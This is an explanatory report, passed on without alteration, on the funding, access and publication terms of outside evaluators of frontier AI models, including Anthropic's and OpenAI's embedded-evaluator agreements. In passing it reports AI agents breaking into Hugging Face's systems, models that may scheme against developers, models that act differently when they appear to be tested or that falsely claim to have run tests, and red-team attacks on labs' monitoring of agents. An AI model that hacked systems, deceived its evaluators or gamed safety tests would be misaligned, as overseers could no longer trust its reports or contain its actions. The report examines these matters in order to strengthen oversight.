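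Egan-Jones objected that it issues only 0.67 percent of ratings by value, and that a small agency's income will depend on fewer clients. It also argued that conflicts of interest are fewer when investors pay, but the evidence on private ratings undermines that argument when the investor is an insurer. Still, the rule affects small agencies most, and Xia's results suggest that having a small agency in the market can make a larger, issuer-paid agency more careful.

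## Who pays the organisations that evaluate frontier AI, and on what terms?

AI companies pay some of the organisations that evaluate their models, while other evaluators refuse company money and rely on donations or taxes. Even an evaluator that takes no payment needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and often its approval to publish the results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on very different terms.

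### How much of the testing do outsiders do?

When a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it often publishes a report called a system card with evaluation results. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as hack into a computer, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Companies run many of these tests themselves. Outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety practices are called third-party evaluators.

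*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear on several developers' cards, and in some cases those developers help fund them.

A small group of charities, companies and governments provides much of the funding, and in the mapping this concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. For example, if 30 grants were each equally likely to come from any of 15 funders, a funder would make two on average, and one making ten would be very surprising. Concentrated funding doesn't by itself make evaluators lenient, since a charity has no obvious reason to want a model to pass. But if one big donor stopped giving, several evaluators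 could be in financial trouble at once.

The mapping covers only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose. If a company leaves an unfavourable outside test off its system card, the test isn't counted, much as investors never saw the ratings that banks rejected before the financial crisis. A simple count also gives a quick test the same weight as a long investigation. Since the mapping doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with different funders, it can't show whether company money makes evaluators lenient.

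Outside evaluators have also had less access to information than a company's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most have been unable to use developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's safeguards work.

### Evaluators that AI companies pay

The clearest current example of an AI developer paying its own evaluator is Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which the two companies announced in September 2026. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought earlier in the year, leads the work. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. They will try to make the models misbehave, test the safeguards, and assess whether the models act in line with human values.

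AFP reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that does not mean Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion. Anthropic said that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Clubic, a French technology site, pointed out a tension between Anthropic paying Accenture directly and saying that its evaluators should not depend on it financially.

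Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A harsh evaluation could put off the customers Accenture hopes to win. Audit firms that sold consulting to their clients had a similar conflict, because an honest report put both their audit and consulting fees at risk.

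More than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September about what independence requires of evaluators. They accepted that evaluators might take payment if it didn't depend on their findings, but said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Accenture seems to fail that condition. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

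OpenAI offers payment to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company may pay for the work directly, subsidise the evaluator's use of its models, or both, and payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator can still worry about the next contract, which was the main problem for the auditor in the earlier example.

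Some evaluators have become more commercial as demand has grown. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a separate team for safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents, and adopted new governance rules meant to keep it to its mission. AI developers are obvious customers for both the evaluations and the products, so Apollo may have more to lose by offending them than it did as a nonprofit.

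Vals AI, a for-profit startup that measures how well models do particular jobs, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Money from investors makes an evaluator less dependent on clients for a while, but investors usually expect it to earn revenue eventually.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a list of its paid work. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and worked for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50.

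Marking a mathematics answer leaves little room for leniency, but a company that has the solutions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then overstate its ability. The holdout set provides a check. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems than on the 50 in the holdout set, it might have learned from the solutions. By paying for the test, OpenAI got more access to it than a company would normally have to an independent exam.

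### Donations and free tokens

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its funding. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Critics have questioned its independence, mainly because of its donors and its staff's personal ties.

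METR has recently become much richer. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), and in August 2026 its *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. The figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it probably doesn't need money from any AI company to keep operating.

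METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies usually bill customers by the token. In one of its reports, METR disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Access to unreleased models is probably the more powerful of these two kinds of support. If a company stopped providing tokens, METR could use donations to buy them, at least for models already on sale, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

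An evaluator that refuses payment still may not have complete control of its report. In September 2026 METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. The agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

Companies also control how much time evaluators have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even a strict evaluator may miss problems with so little time, so a short deadline can help a company without any leniency from the evaluator.

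### Government evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two government evaluators in its survey of the field, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As government agencies, they don't have to win contracts from AI companies to survive. They may still receive some industry support, because a company can contribute money or computing resources to one programme of an agency that taxpayers otherwise fund.

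Governments also support private evaluators. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders, and the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, pays METR for technical advice and has hired Epoch AI as a consultant. An evaluator that takes government money has less to lose by offending an AI company, but it has more reason to avoid offending the government.

### What the White House accord requires

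Pressure for closer outside scrutiny grew after July 2026, when autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon afterwards promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

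On September 29 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It calls for four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
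2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no government auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate the payment, the scope and the right to publish. A company could meet the accord's third requirement with an evaluator that it pays and can replace.

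That would be less of a problem if the board committee hired and paid the evaluator, as audit committees do with financial auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the accord apparently doesn't give the committee either role.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of the two people said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

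The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

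A company's control over what an evaluator publishes depends on what counts as confidential. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define the term broadly enough to include the output of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work on them. The evaluator must also get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research. Under those terms, an evaluator that discovered an unreleased model lying to its users would need OpenAI's consent to tell anyone. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, which is reasonable, but the wording would let it block much more.

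The companies have secrets to protect. An evaluator who works inside one developer and then another could reveal, even unintentionally, how the first trains its models. Reuters reported that the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The ban would protect secrets but could leave a small evaluator dependent on a single company.

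The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how a company can influence an evaluator that it doesn't pay. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate, and METR took no payment for the work. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

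OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report.

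That is unusually direct evidence, because auditors almost never admit that they thought about keeping the client's goodwill while writing a report. It shows that an evaluator can feel this pressure even when no money changes hands. It doesn't show that the report was lenient, because nobody knows what the investigators would have written without the worry.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 15, about a week after the talks Reuters described, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally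 try to share architecture details when they really matter.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it may say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement.

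Defining the categories in advance makes a big difference, because a company with a general right of approval can object to a passage for being embarrassing and never has to explain why. Here Anthropic would have to claim that the passage revealed, for example, customer data, and METR could publicly dispute the claim. Readers couldn't check who was right, but they would know the two disagreed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels:

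| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (SecureBio) | What Anthropic provides for a particular review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but with the limited redactions |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Without approval, but with the limited redactions |

New evaluators start with less access and less freedom while Anthropic checks that they are competent and can keep secrets. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. There are sensible reasons for a trial period, but it means that an evaluator has to earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish freely. An evaluator that wants more access and freedom might therefore avoid upsetting Anthropic.

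AFP reported in September that METR planned to pay for its part of the work itself, so this is not a client-pays arrangement, but Anthropic did choose the evaluator. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners are there by law, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

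### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Details collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the agreements cover narrower questions than METR's work at Anthropic.

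| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that one training run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees tell them |
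| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies. It isn't clear whether the other three accepted OpenAI's standing offer to pay its assessors. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the owners of an evaluator could gain far more from selling it to an AI company than from any evaluation contract.

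In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which of its own employees the team can interview, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

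Apollo's terms on publication are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

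Suppose an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. If the warning appears in documents that Apollo can see, Apollo can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If the only evidence is the employee's word, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the story. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to expose problems that nobody wrote down.

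Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

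Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers in October. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but Korbak and one of the others believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows better than most outsiders how it deals with evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made employees more nervous about talking to outside evaluators.

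OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI probably meets those commitments, because the accord requires so little.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first project with a second in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not yet settled its scope. Both evaluators may therefore be writing up their first findings while they wait for OpenAI to agree to the next round of access.

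## Does the evidence about regulators and auditors apply to AI evaluators?

Some of the evidence applies to AI evaluators. The findings about private inspectors apply best, because AI companies choose who evaluates them, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies and Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. The findings about agencies funded by compulsory fees apply less well, because American AI companies can still decide whether to give an evaluator access. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators are lenient, so the argument rests on comparisons, incentives and a small number of published reports.

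| | Nuclear regulator | Financial auditor | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the check compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for listed companies | Mostly not |
| Can the overseer penalise the firm? | Yes, it can fine the owner or shut the reactor | No, but it can refuse to approve the accounts | No, but it can publish criticism if its agreement allows |
| Who selects the overseer? | Law | The company's audit committee | The AI company |
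| How many firms does it check? | The owners of 95 reactors | Hundreds or more, at a large audit firm | A handful of frontier developers |
| Can people sue over a careless check? | Rarely | Yes, sometimes for ruinous sums | Largely untested |
| Who checks its accuracy? | Congress, the courts and an inspector general | A public regulator, the PCAOB | Nobody routinely |

The first row is starting to change. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A European code of practice already commits the companies that sign it to giving qualified outside evaluators enough access, information and time. But under the Illinois law the company still commissions its own audit, which is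 roughly the system Gujarat had before the trial.

### Which findings carry over?

The evidence on choosing an inspector is the most relevant. Chilean car testers began misreporting as soon as drivers could choose another tester, and AI companies can also choose another evaluator. The pressure on AI evaluators is weaker for now, because a car that fails its test can't legally stay on the road, whereas an AI company can usually release a model whatever an evaluator thinks of it. A false pass is therefore worth less to the company, but it would become more valuable if laws, insurers or big customers required a good report. When insurers' capital requirements depended on private credit ratings, insurers turned to lenient ones, and AI evaluations could also become more lenient as more comes to depend on them.

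The evidence on familiarity also seems relevant. Audit teams found fewer violations at supplier factories they had visited before. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies by his own count, expects the same of evaluators who work inside an AI company. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that they will get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither had data on embedded AI evaluators, who had barely started work. Chiodo also thinks that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, even though this contact could bias them.

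Repeating the auditor's measurements, probably the remedy that mattered most in Gujarat, is harder to copy for AI evaluations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

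AI models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing them. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the kind of person the models were told they were talking to. Krywko reports that the models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Two honest teams could therefore get different results from the same model. Tests of ability are easier to repeat, since a model either solves a mathematics problem or doesn't.

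Reputation is a weaker safeguard for the same reason. Investors eventually find out whether a AAA bond has defaulted. But if a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, an evaluator who calls the risk negligible will look right 98 times out of 100.

The evidence that fees made drug regulators or bank supervisors lenient is weak. But this is little reason to think fees won't make AI evaluators lenient, because AI developers can dismiss the evaluators they hire, which drug companies cannot do to the FDA.

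### Access can work like a fee

An auditor who fears dismissal is thinking about future fees. An evaluator who takes no fee can still fear losing future access. Suppose an unpaid evaluator expects to publish four reports a year on one company's unreleased models for the next three years, and a blunt report would raise the chance of losing access by 25 percentage points. Being blunt then costs it three future reports on average:

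0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3

An evaluator with no interest in money might soften a paragraph to save those three reports, and sincerely believe the public was better off. Dedication to the work protects well against bribery, but it makes this kind of pressure stronger. The people who investigated the Hugging Face incident described a similar worry. More donations wouldn't relieve the pressure, because donors can't supply an unreleased model.

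A company can apply this pressure without ending the relationship. It can offer fewer days, less data or a narrower question next time, and outsiders may never learn why. A well-known evaluator has some protection, since journalists would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access after a harsh report. A small evaluator that isn't invited back has much less protection.

There are also very few companies to evaluate. METR lists five developers with which it has tried out risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If its work were split equally among them, each would account for 20 percent. US rules bar a credit-rating agency from rating a client that supplies at least 10 percent of its revenue. An evaluator of frontier models could hardly meet a similar limit on the share of its access that comes from any one developer.

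*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats control over resources as part of independence. In its framework, an evaluator controls a charitable grant while it lasts, but only partly controls free credits from a provider, because the provider can withdraw them. The researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence. That result follows partly from how the framework defines independence, and the researchers did not examine whether the dependent evaluators reported milder findings.

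Anthropic's standard for independent evaluators is hard for any outsider to meet. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it does depend on Anthropic operationally, in the ordinary sense of the word, because it can't assess Anthropic's internal models without the company's computers, data and permission.

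### Donors with stakes in AI companies

The most detailed criticism of the evaluators' backers is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by the social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026). It maps the money and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

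Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were "Cleaner Futures". It's a fair question, and it fits METR's own policy of telling staff to list every possible conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Forbes had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife moved up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic into a nonprofit. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely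 in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

METR's published list of supporters includes neither of the two organisations through which Bass says the money flows. However, the list is incomplete, and some of the supporters on it are pooled funds, whose original donors are harder to trace. A connection through Jaan Tallinn is easier to establish. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants that METR received.

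A donor with a big stake could lose a lot from a harsh evaluation. If a report cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent, a 0.8 percent stake would lose about $77 million, slightly more than the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. But this would make METR lenient only if the donor cared more about the shares than about the cause, and METR knew or suspected this. Someone who gives money to prevent an AI catastrophe may well want evaluators to be strict, so the donor's stake is weak evidence of bias, though it is still a good reason for disclosure.

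### Staff ties and shared beliefs

Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small pool of people. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviews AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment question covers only staff who work for the company being evaluated, or for a direct competitor, during the evaluation. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

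One member of METR's team was talking to Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company, but the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so readers could find out about them. In another case, someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show it.

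Evidence from banking suggests some caution about assuming that the prospect of an industry job makes evaluators lenient. State examiners were closer in strictness to the tougher federal examiners in states where more state examiners left for jobs in finance, which is the opposite of what that assumption predicts. An evaluator who wants a job at an AI company might likewise try to impress it with a clever finding. Still, an evaluator who is negotiating a salary with the company has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it, and METR could have kept that person off the assessment.

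Some ties could make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle such cases by letting an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

It is harder for evaluators to declare beliefs they share with an AI company than to declare shares they own in it. An evaluator who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to look for danger, but may also trust a company whose leaders express the same fear. They might test carefully for loss of control and pay less attention to everyday harms. These guesses are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

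### OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3.

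This was a failure of disclosure. Nobody has shown that the money affected the marking or that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it measured a score of about 10 percent and published it, even though the result was awkward for OpenAI, which had paid for the test. The lower score doesn't prove the first one wrong, because the two tests used different versions of the model, different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing.

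### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners or nuclear inspectors?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners stationed inside large banks, and Bak-Coleman thinks the idea is based on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Industry pays for nearly all nuclear inspection and much of bank supervision, so readers might take both comparisons as evidence that industry money is harmless.

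A reactor owner pays a compulsory charge to a public authority, which hires the inspector, decides where to send them and can punish the owner for violations they find. The owner can't remove the inspector and owes the annual fee whatever the inspector reports. An embedded AI evaluator, by contrast, needs the company's permission to be there. METR depends less on the industry's money than a nuclear inspector does, but far more on the company's permission. Accenture depends on Anthropic for both money and permission.

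The difference in scale is also large. In a comment published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Large banks, by contrast, get teams of examiners whose members rotate, and supervisors can draw on decades of experience.

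With legal authority, AI evaluators would no longer need the company's permission, but that wouldn't fix everything. They would still have to work beside the company's staff every day. Washington Mutual's examiners had legal authority and found serious problems, but the bank still failed.

The investor David Sacks argued that a public regulator would hobble the industry and leave AI models waiting in long queues. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences (Fortune, 2026). The FDA's history partly supports him, since drug reviews were slow until fees paid for more reviewers. But queues form when firms need approval before they can act, and a resident AI inspector wouldn't have to approve every model, just as bank examiners don't approve every loan.

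### Do evaluations reassure people wrongly?

Some campaigners against developing superintelligence think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a worrying result achieves little when no law forces a company to act on it. They also object that testing one model at a time lets companies continue until an outsider proves that something is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Finally, they say the public may take an evaluator's silence about the larger danger as reassurance.

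The last point is the strongest because it can be true even if the evaluator isn't lenient. METR did not consider its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude to be audits, since it had too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to publish its findings, but newspaper readers could easily have mistaken them for audits.

Defenders reply that a law can't require audits if nobody knows how to do them, so voluntary work helps make compulsory audits possible. The Illinois law is some evidence for this, because AVERI, an AI auditing organisation founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, endorsed the bill before it passed.

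Evaluators can also point to the problems they have published about AI companies' work. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In May 2026, METR (2026) released a review concluding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR kept that conclusion in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number at OpenAI.

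The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was milder. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had seen the private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR needed access to non-public information to make this correction.

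METR published that review on November 5, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, alongside a broader assessment based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the team had some disagreements. Whether this finding is adverse depends on the reader, because it will alarm people who fear losing control of AI but may make investors want to buy the shares.

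Readers also have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

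These reports show that dependence on access doesn't always silence an evaluator, but they don't rule out that it makes evaluators more lenient. A lenient overseer can publish plenty of criticism and still publish less than a stricter one would have. State bank examiners, for example, were clearly more lenient than federal ones, yet they made 38 percent of the downgrades.

### How to measure leniency in AI evaluation

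No published study seems to have measured whether payment, access or donors' interests make AI evaluators more lenient. Existing work maps who funds evaluators or who controls the resources they need. Published reviews can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic had METR review the parts of its August risk report on automated research and misaligned behaviour, and SecureBio review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If two evaluators never judge the same thing, researchers can't compare their leniency as economists did with state and federal bank examiners.

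To run a good study, researchers would need to know the right answers in advance. They could train several models with hidden faults, such as falsely claiming to have run tests. They would then randomly assign evaluation teams to two groups, with the same fee, time and access. In one group, the developer would choose which teams to invite back. In the other, teams would be chosen by lottery. Each team would give the researchers a sealed verdict before writing its public report.

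If the teams that depended on the developer were more likely than the other teams to leave out of the public report a fault they had recorded in the sealed verdict, that would be deliberate leniency. If they also missed more faults in the sealed verdicts, the likely cause would be unconscious bias, since random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled. Researchers could test the effect of who pays separately by adding groups in which the developer, rather than an outside source, paid the same fee.

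The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose independent teams report 80 percent of the faults and dependent teams report 60 percent. Researchers would need about 80 verdicts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With eight faults per team, that means at least ten teams in each group, and probably more, because a team that misses one fault is more likely to miss another. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, so researchers would have to recruit graduate students or security contractors as well. The teams would also know that they were in an experiment, which might make them more willing than usual to report faults.

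A cheaper study could use real evaluations. Evaluators would deposit a draft with a third party before the company saw it. Readers would then rate how severe the draft and the final report sounded, without knowing which was which. Honest corrections of fact should make some findings harsher and others milder, so if reports nearly always became milder after the company commented, that would be good evidence of pressure. The comparison would miss anything the evaluators had already softened in the draft.

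## Which funding rules stop the payer from influencing the result?

A firm has least influence over its inspector when someone else chooses the inspector and a third party checks the work. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for that combination. Changing only how the firm's money reaches the inspector probably does less. So far, American states with laws on AI evaluation have mostly let the developer choose the evaluator.

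| Rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
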